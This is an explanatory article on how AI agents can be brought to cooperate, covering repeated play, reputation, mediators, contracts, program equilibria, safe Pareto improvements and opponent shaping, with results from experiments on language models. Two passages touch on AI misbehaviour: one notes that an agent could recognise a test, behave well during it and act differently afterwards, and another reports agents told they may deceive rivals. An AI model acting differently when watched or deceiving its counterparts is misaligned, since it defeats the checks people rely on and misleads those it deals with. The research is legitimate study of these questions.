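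Swerving is the better choice if the other driver has more than a one in six chance of driving on. Suppose two learning agents, A and B, both start with about that chance of driving on, but A's is slightly higher. B learns to swerve, which raises A's average payoff from driving on, and they settle on the equilibrium that favours A. The small difference in their starting behaviour determines who gets 1 and who gets −5. Each developer therefore has a reason to release an agent that already drives on, and if both do, their agents start by crashing.

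Even a central planner who knows every agent's payoffs may have no fast way to find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

The folk theorem in game theory establishes that playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly also creates several equilibria, some of them cooperative. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) examines social dilemmas that unfold over many actions. In such a game, an agent has to learn cooperation as a pattern of behaviour instead of choosing it as a single move from a payoff table. Purely selfish learners failed to learn it in the games Cleanup and Harvest.

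*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested two learning algorithms on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. The agents were small sequence models, which could use the whole history of a game. When they trained only against each other, they ended in mutual defection across ten runs from different random starts. They learned to cooperate when their training also included a varied pool of other opponents.

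## Do repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts make agents cooperate?

Suppose the two washing-machine firms order chips every month instead of once. Each firm's agent can then base its next order on what its rival just did. Repetition is one of four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for agents without changing what they want. The others are reputation, a mediator that acts on the agents' behalf, and a contract under which one agent pays another. Unlike an auction, all four leave the agents free to play the original game as before.

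### Repetition

After each order, let δ be the probability that the firms will order again. Suppose both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means ordering honestly until somebody pads and then padding forever. An agent that stays honest gets 2 points a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that pads gets 3 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

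2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

With δ at 0.8, the firms can expect five rounds, so honesty is worth 10 points and padding is worth 7. This incentive holds only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew the twelfth order was the last, both would pad it. Nothing in round 12 could then reward honesty in round 11, so they would pad the eleventh order too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

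Cooperating with those who have cooperated with you is called direct reciprocity. Tit-for-tat, a milder form than grim trigger, starts honestly and then copies the other agent's last move. It did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In the chip game, it also needs δ to be at least one half. Both strategies cope poorly with accidents. After one mistaken order, two grim-trigger agents pad forever, and two tit-for-tat agents take turns padding.

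The folk theorem generalises this result. If some pattern of play gives each agent a higher average payoff than it can secure on its own, then some equilibrium produces those payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. An agent in the chip game can secure 1 by always padding, so mutual honesty qualifies, but so do much less equal arrangements. For example, agent A could pad every third order while B stays honest, which gives A an average of 7/3 and B 4/3. B accepts this because A will pad forever if B ever pads. Permanent mutual padding is also an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by being honest with a rival that will pad whatever happens.

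### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice cannot repay one another directly, but they can still practise indirect reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have cooperated with others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which one agent can give up an amount c so that a stranger gains b. If everyone can see what everyone has done, cooperation can last when each round counts for at least c/b as much as the one before. In the chip game, an agent that orders honestly loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so the threshold is again one half. If only the two participants see what happened, rational agents can sustain only universal defection.

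The agents also need to know whom a past defector was facing. Suppose everyone pads against any agent with padding on its record, and an honest agent A meets D, which padded against an honest partner last month. Padding would get A 1 point now instead of 0, but A's later partners would see the padding and punish A. So A does better by ordering honestly, even though D then gets 3 points. If every agent reasons this way, no one punishes D.

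The remedy is to let an agent keep its good name when it defects against a partner with a bad one, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls "justified punishment". Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compare four rules for assigning reputations:

| What the agent did | Image score | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
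|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated with a good partner** | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| **Defected against a good partner** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Cooperated with a bad partner** | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| **Defected against a bad partner** | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

Image scoring judges an agent only by its own action, so A's reputation suffers if it punishes D. Simple standing and stern judging both let an agent punish D without harming its reputation. Stern judging, unlike simple standing, also marks an agent as bad if it keeps cooperating with D, because it leaves the punishment to others. Both rules require more information than image scoring. To judge D's padding, A must know whether D's partner was in good standing, which depends on how that partner had treated its own partners.

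Reputation rules for groups also have to handle a mix of good and bad members. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that all the stable rules that sustain cooperation in groups follow the same principle, "all good, help; one bad, halt". A single defector can therefore stop cooperation for everyone in its group.

### Mediators

The imaginary mediator in the definition of a correlated equilibrium only recommends moves. That would not help the chip buyers, because padding stays the better choice whatever the mediator recommends. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a stronger kind of mediator, which acts for any agent that delegates to it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) explain in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a mediator has a plan for every possible group of delegators, and that an agent cannot pretend to delegate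 while acting for itself.

For the chip buyers, a suitable mediator orders honestly for both firms if both delegate, and pads for a firm that delegates alone. Agent A's payoffs are then:

| A's choice | B orders honestly | B pads | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order honestly** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pad** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A never does worse by delegating than by padding, and it does better if B also delegates. But both agents padding is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose rival pads gets 1 whether it pads or delegates.

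Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in every symmetric game, some mediator can make it an equilibrium for all agents to delegate to it, with the highest total welfare as the result. In this equilibrium, no agent gains by leaving alone. Preventing groups from leaving together is harder because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Contracts

A mediator chooses actions but cannot move payoffs from one agent to another. A contract can. Suppose both chip buyers sign an agreement that a firm that pads while the other is honest must pay the other 1.5 points:

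| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Honest ordering now earns half a point more whatever the other agent does, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. If either agent refuses to sign, they play the original game and get 1 each, so both have a reason to sign.

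*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this contract to introduce a general method for learning agents. One agent proposes payments that depend on what happens in the game, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. The paper contrasts this method with two weaker ones. Voluntary gifts of reward cannot change a game's equilibria, because nothing commits an agent to giving them. Agents could also bind themselves to actions without payment, but in the Cleanup game no agent would agree to clear waste while the others ate the apples.

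Payments also help when cooperation would otherwise leave someone worse off. In one simulation, an ambulance waits behind a line of cars at a merge. For each moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and a car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance through makes the cars slightly worse off, so it is a Pareto improvement only if the ambulance pays them.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total welfare. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so agents would carry out any threat they make. The theorem assumes that all agents observe the full situation and that a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

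The agent that proposes the contract also keeps the whole gain. In the chip game, B gets 1 if it refuses, so A can charge B a signing fee of 1 point, which leaves A with 3 and B with 1. If several agents may make proposals, the split can be fairer, but the guarantee no longer holds. Limiting the size of payments could also protect the weaker side, though it might reduce total welfare.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint result at every group size, while selfish agents and agents that could only make gifts ended up defecting. Agents with contracts did less well under standard training in larger versions of the game Cleanup, because they had to learn which contracts to accept while still learning how to play under them. The researchers therefore had the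 agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first. In the more complex games, agents trained this way almost always matched or outperformed a single controller trained to maximise total reward. However, the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, so the agents only had to settle the size of a payment, such as the price of clearing one piece of waste in Cleanup.

### Language models under all four arrangements

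In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove one theorem that covers all four arrangements. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then each arrangement has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. In all the proofs, much as in grim trigger, agents follow the better plan and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. For reputation, the proof needs records that reach back through partners' partners. With shorter records, it establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would not carry out.

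The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will find it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection, with agents refusing any contract on offer, remains an equilibrium of the social dilemmas they study. To see what language models do in practice, they tested six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. They instructed each to maximise its own points.

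The four games were the chip buyers' prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to give up a point. Each point given up returns half a point to every player. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Neutral labels for the actions made the games harder to recognise.

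With repetition and reputation, agents had an 80% chance of playing another round and could see what had happened in the last three rounds. With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect. Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The table gives the share of the possible gain that agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for single games are average payoffs converted to this scale.

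| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
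| **Contract** | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Without any of these arrangements, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. Contracts did best on average, though much of their lead came from the public goods game, and repetition did better in the trust game.

Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Once a contract was in force, choosing the best action was easy. With a good mediator, agents still had to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to do so even when that mediator had won. Contracts could also confuse agents. In a Stag Hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble under contracts,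 although reputation brought the group close to the full payoff.

Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, to simulate users gradually switching to the models that earned most. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those that earned more than the others gained share. Without a mechanism, the achieved gain fell from 7% to 2% as the models that cooperated more, such as GPT-4o, died out. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it rose to at least 99%, because models that cooperated under these arrangements earned more.

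Early success did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 from universal defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Qwen fell from second place to second-last as the population changed.

The models don't learn during this simulation. Only their shares of the population change, so the results don't show how an agent trained to exploit a mediator or a contract would behave. Three runs per match-up are too few to support conclusions about particular pairs of models, and Tewolde and colleagues rely on results averaged over many match-ups. Developers have since released stronger models. The experiment's software also guaranteed enforcement by carrying out every mediator's plan and making every contract payment.

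### Why reputation did so badly

Theory predicts that agents will cooperate more when they know more about past partners and when another round is more likely. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less in both cases, with the second result coming from extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, and they defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. When partners changed every round, a few early defections could spread distrust through the group.

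Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation when agents could talk about one another. In their experiment, no pair met twice, and the agent affected by each decision posted a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The four reasoning models they tested never cooperated without these messages, but cooperated in 69 to 100% of rounds with them. These models mostly stopped cooperating when they knew that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, as the theory predicts. Some chat models kept cooperating even then, although it left them worse off.

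Part of the difference may come from the set-up. In the main tests by Zhu and colleagues, all the agents in a community ran on the same model, and each round counted for 99% as much as the one before, so a good reputation mattered far more than in *CoopEval*. But the messages also helped agents judge one another. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with just a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. An agent that sees only a history of moves must work out for itself who deserved punishment, and other agents may reach a different answer.

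Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, however, finds that language models judge reputation too forgivingly to prevent exploitation reliably in the long run. The harshness in *CoopEval* concerns how models act rather than how they rate others, so a community might suffer from both forgiving ratings and harsh actions.

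### Contracts that agents negotiate

The contracts in *CoopEval* were short lists of payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated contracts that were closer to business deals. Two agents crossed a board of red and blue squares, and each move used up a chip of the matching colour. Apart from a few neutral chips, one agent started with only red chips and the other with only blue. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each leftover chip was worth 5.

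Agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, agents failed to pay 32% of the time, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. These figures include agents that had run out of chips as well as those that chose not to pay.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that did not have the chips it owed scored zero for the whole game. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the other model reread the negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded version and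 46% with the ordinary-language version.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, so the difference came from what the agents did afterwards. Both kinds usually covered too few squares for both agents to finish, so the agents needed further trades. Agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed and accepted fewer of these trades, often on the grounds that the contract made them unnecessary.

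On other boards, one agent could finish alone and the other could not. The coded contract raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger agent's, so it was closer to a favour than to mutual benefit. An agent loyal to its principal would have negotiated for something in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify how a new route and a suitable payment could leave both better off. Each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, so negotiations between different companies' agents could go differently.

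### Who would enforce these arrangements?

Repetition is the only one of the four that needs no outside help, but it requires each firm to know what the other did. A firm that receives fewer chips than it expected may be unable to tell whether its rival padded its order or the supplier ran short. If the firm is playing grim trigger and wrongly blames its rival, it will never cooperate with that rival again.

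Reputation requires agents to have lasting identities. Dafoe and colleagues describe a reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral when it deals with strangers. The collateral is worthless if a firm can shut down an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name. Wyse and colleagues make this point about AI agents in general, since their owners can create and end them at will. Dafoe and colleagues therefore say that a reputation system needs identity verification, among other things. Attaching the record to the firm rather than the agent would remove most of the benefit of replacing the agent.

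A mediator has to control every channel through which an agent can act. Otherwise, a chip buyer could delegate its order to the mediator and then place a second one by email, getting the benefits of delegating while still inflating its total order.

Contracts require evidence and a way to collect payment. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, signing a contract directly changes the agents' rewards, so they cannot break it. Real firms, however, can dispute what happened. If an investigator could prove padding only half the time, a padder facing a payment of 1.5 would lose 0.75 on average, less than the 1 point it gains by padding. The payment would have to exceed 2 to make honesty dominant again, even if investigators never blamed an honest firm. An enforcer must also know what the agents agreed. Wyse and colleagues favour code for its precision, but warn that code may work less well when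 the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses shared systems that could supply some of what is missing. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could make payments without waiting for either side. Incident reporting would collect information about harmful events, and rollbacks would undo an agent's actions, such as a padded order that the supplier has not yet filled. The paper leaves open whether private companies would provide enough of these commitment devices and when the law should enforce promises between agents. A smart contract for the chip buyers would still need somebody to report how many chips each firm needed, and each firm would have a reason to exaggerate.

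## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's code?

Contracts and mediators need somebody to enforce them. Software agents can instead show each other the programs that will make their decisions. Suppose the chip supplier asks each washing-machine firm for a short ordering program instead of an order. The supplier's computer gives each program the other's code, runs both and fills the orders they produce.

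Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011) traces this idea to a 1988 article and credits Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) with developing it formally. A set of submitted programs is a program equilibrium if no participant would gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz's main example is a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. If both firms submit it, both order honestly and get 2. If firm B submits anything else, firm A's program pads its order, so B gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program, even though they order only once.

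Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in any game, as long as each participant gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This result is close to the folk theorem for repeated games, and it allows similarly unequal outcomes, such as firm A padding a third of the time while B always orders honestly.

The exact-copy program's weakness is that it compares text rather than behaviour. If B's programmer renames a variable, A's program defects, even though B's program would have acted the same way. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls this equilibrium fragile. To cooperate this way, rival firms would have to agree on every character of the program in advance.

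### Proving that the other program will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces comparing texts with searching for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because then there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

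Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that they cooperate with each other. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. Anyone can check this from the code, and so can the proof system. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out, Löb's theorem does the rest. The theorem, from 1955, establishes that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument runs as follows:

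1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true".
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both L and the fact that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of P.
3. The code guarantees that P is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, P is true. But that is what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, P is true, and the system can prove this too.

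Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates. The two programs can have different texts, because the argument uses only what they do.

Because a real program cannot search for proofs forever, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used proof-checking software to confirm that two copies of such a program cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

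Duclaux and colleagues also studied a program that sounds friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other. The program is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and in their proof system, making that swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Two copies therefore do the opposite of what two FairBots do. When the program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

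These programs are hard to use in practice because searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too much computation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what the programs would do without running them. They could not determine the outcome of some pairings, because a proof that a search will fail may be longer than the search allows.

### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld's program simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. His program avoids this by cooperating with a small probability e, without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move.

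When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program before it in the chain then copies that choice, so both firms order honestly. When e is 0.05, the chain averages 20 programs.

A program that always defects gets 3 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies the defection. Its average payoff is

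3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e,

which is less than 2 when e is below one half. With e at 0.05, the defector gets 1.1, when it could have had 2 by submitting the same program as its rival. Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 in that match, so its protection against defectors is slightly weaker than FairBot's.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each simulation acts like an earlier round of a repeated game. The chance of simulating, 1 − e, corresponds to δ, the chance of another round. In the chip game, tit-for-tat needs δ to be at least one half, and the simulation program likewise needs 1 − e to be at least one half. With three firms, however, each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more, so the number of simulations would keep growing if e were small. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* offers a solution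 and also covers agents with private information.

Programs built on different principles can cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and a FairBot with limited search cooperate with each other. It also describes a stricter proof-based program that cooperates only with programs that reliably defect against defectors. Oesterheld's program can fail to meet this condition because it sometimes cooperates with a defector.

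### Partial similarity

Few firms would show a rival all their code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only a score for how different their decision rules are, and the score may be inexact. An agent can cooperate when the score is low and defect when it is high.

In the chip game, an agent gains 0.01 on average for each percentage point by which it becomes less likely to order honestly, and loses 0.02 for each percentage point by which its rival does. An agent therefore gains nothing by cheating if its rival's probability of ordering honestly falls by at least half as much as its own. For the rival to respond this way, the score must rise when the agent starts to cheat, and a score based on superficial features of the code might not.

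Duclaux and colleagues tested how much eight programs needed to know about each other to cooperate. They measured transparency from 0, when a program learns nothing about which of the eight it faces, to 1, when it knows exactly. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80% confident, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47, but one appeared at 0.48 and every simulated population reached it. When 50% confidence was enough, the threshold was 0.14 if programs received information about behaviour and 0.07 if they received it about code. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but cooperation can require much less than full transparency.

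### Language models that read and write strategies

Programs that analyse other programs did badly in early tests. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's code, but the top finishers ignored the other programs' code because analysing it was unreliable.

Language models read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices, as Oesterheld's program does. Newer models would probably score higher, but the question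 was easier than a chip buyer's because the opponent in the test did not read code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could study its rival's previous program before writing a new one. While running, the new program could also read the rival's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were told to do so without deception, and others were allowed to deceive when it helped.

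The programs read their rivals' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of moves, so much of the cooperation probably came from repetition. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which more successful types of agent spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, agents collected coins on a grid and could take coins that belonged to the other agent. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in that game.

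Language models can also help write proofs. In about two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof in the work by Duclaux and colleagues. The software checked every proof, so nobody had to trust the models' reasoning. Using models this way could make proof-based cooperation more practical for short programs.

### Can agents read a neural network?

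A language-model agent that places orders itself has no short program to read. Its behaviour depends on its instructions and on billions of numerical weights, and reading the weights is little help in predicting what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their small programs with large neural networks. They expect some help from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network.

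A computer can check that two agents have identical weights and instructions without understanding either. But both firms would have to use the same model, and an update by either one would end the cooperation. Proving that an agent will order honestly is much harder for a large network than for a ten-line program. Simulation looks more practical, because a firm only has to run its rival's agent. But the rival would have to hand over a working copy, along with confidential instructions such as the highest price it would pay.

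The agent must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from a real order. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if agents can always change their actions without changing what others observe about them, reading code leaves the possible outcomes the same as in the original game, leaving aside equilibria in which participants choose programs at random. The chip buyers would therefore still pad their orders. Tests of an agent's behaviour have the same weakness if the agent can recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently afterwards.

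A firm could instead have its language model write a short program that places the order, as in the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. This suits a decision about a single quantity better than an open-ended negotiation. Somebody would still have to guarantee that the program the rival reads is the one that runs, and that the firm cannot place a second order by email. The chip supplier could guarantee both, but the firms would then depend on an outsider, much as they would with a mediator.

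### Racing to commit

Agents can read each other's programs perfectly and still end up in conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to each.

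Suppose each principal expects the other's program to demand its favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. Each principal's best response is then to submit a program that always insists. If both do so, their assistants insist on different slots and the meeting never takes place, because each principal was wrong about the other's program.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a general version of this danger. Agents that choose actions for their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, so that others have to adapt to them. In the game of chicken, this gives each developer a reason to release a car that is already committed to driving on. If agents commit too soon, the results can be disastrous.

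Readable code can make such a race worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones. A waiting period might help if each side could withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's. But someone would have to enforce the wait, and agents might rush to commit before it began.

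### Making conflict less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for ways to improve outcomes even if nobody can predict how the agents will bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, and may leave at least one better off, however the agents would have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties whose agents would go to war over territory. The parties could instead tell their agents to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

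Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the idea to a game of chicken. Driver B has an extra option, conceding, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose it by default, because swerving always gives B more. The drivers agree that each will write down "drive on" or "swerve", and that these words will determine what they actually do and who pays whom:

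| What they choose | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both drive on** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only A drives on** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only B drives on** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "drive on" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3 of its 8 points. If both write "drive on", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve, and each gets −2 on average. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to choose each word as they had to choose the matching action. Neither is worse off, whatever they would have done.

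This reasoning requires a binding agreement, and it assumes that agents never choose an option that is always worse than another. It also assumes that they play the rescaled game as they would the original. That is doubtful for language models, whose choices can depend on how a game is described. A model might drive on more often if it lost 2 points in a crash instead of 9, even though the other payoffs had changed to match.

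Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe an agreement that works without the option to concede. If both drivers write "drive on", they both swerve instead, and each gives 12 of its points to an outside investor. Each still ends up with −9, but the investor gains 24. The drivers sell the right to these points in advance. If the investor thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "drive on", the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point, which the drivers can share. The investor must have no influence over the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price before they choose.

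Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe Pareto improvements were much more common in randomly generated two-player games when players could pay each other. Payments can also make these improvements easier to compute. Oesterheld and Conitzer had proved that finding one is NP-complete under some assumptions, but linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds those that use payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes the demands on enforcement by studying improvements that rely on commitments others can check afterwards.

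A principal might still refuse an improvement for fear of weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, they keep to the default. If the principals are confident that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate, each does at least as well by using such a program.

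Under similar assumptions, each principal is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example this payoff is 1, so the assistants would fall back on slot 3 instead of failing to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general. They assume that the programs can read each other exactly.

When several improvements are possible, the principals must also agree on one, and they may disagree about which is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this choice harder because they give the two sides more ways to divide the gain.

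## Can learning agents teach each other to cooperate?

An agent that keeps learning has no fixed code for a rival to read, but the rival can influence what it learns. Suppose firm B's agent keeps shifting towards whichever way of ordering has earned the most. If firm A's agent orders honestly only after B's agent has done so, B's agent will learn that honest ordering earns more. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this influence into account. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including a potential partner. Most learning algorithms treat the other agent's behaviour as fixed, which is why two agents that use them usually end up padding their orders. Researchers call such agents naive learners.

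### Anticipating the other agent's next update

An agent's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Let V_A be agent A's expected total payoff, which depends on both agents' parameters. A naive learner repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

new θ_A = θ_A + δ ∇_A V_A

The gradient ∇_A V_A measures how V_A changes with each of A's parameters, and δ sets the size of the step.

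Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, in which A maximises the payoff it would get after B's next learning step. If B is a naive learner with step size η, that step is η ∇_B V_B. For small steps, A's rule becomes:

new θ_A = θ_A + δ ∇_A V_A + δη (∇_B V_A) · (∇_A ∇_B V_B)

The extra term multiplies the effect of B's behaviour on A's payoff by the effect of A's behaviour on what B learns. It pushes A towards behaviour that teaches B to act in A's favour.

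In a single chip order, the extra term is zero. Padding earns B exactly one point more whatever A does, so A cannot change what B learns. Repeated orders make shaping possible. Suppose A orders honestly with probability r after an honest order from B and always pads after a padded one, while B orders honestly with probability q each month. Their average monthly payoffs are:

A: 1 + (2 − r)q

B: 1 + (2r − 1)q

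B learns to be honest only if r is above one half, because otherwise its payoff does not rise with q. A naive learner in A's place would lower r, because each honest order costs it a point. When r and q are both 0.5, its gradient is −0.5. LOLA adds 3η to this gradient (1.5 × 2 × η), because A gains 1.5 points per unit of q, and each unit of r raises B's reward for honesty by 2. A therefore raises r if η is above one sixth. If r reaches 1, A copies B's last order, as in tit-for-tat.

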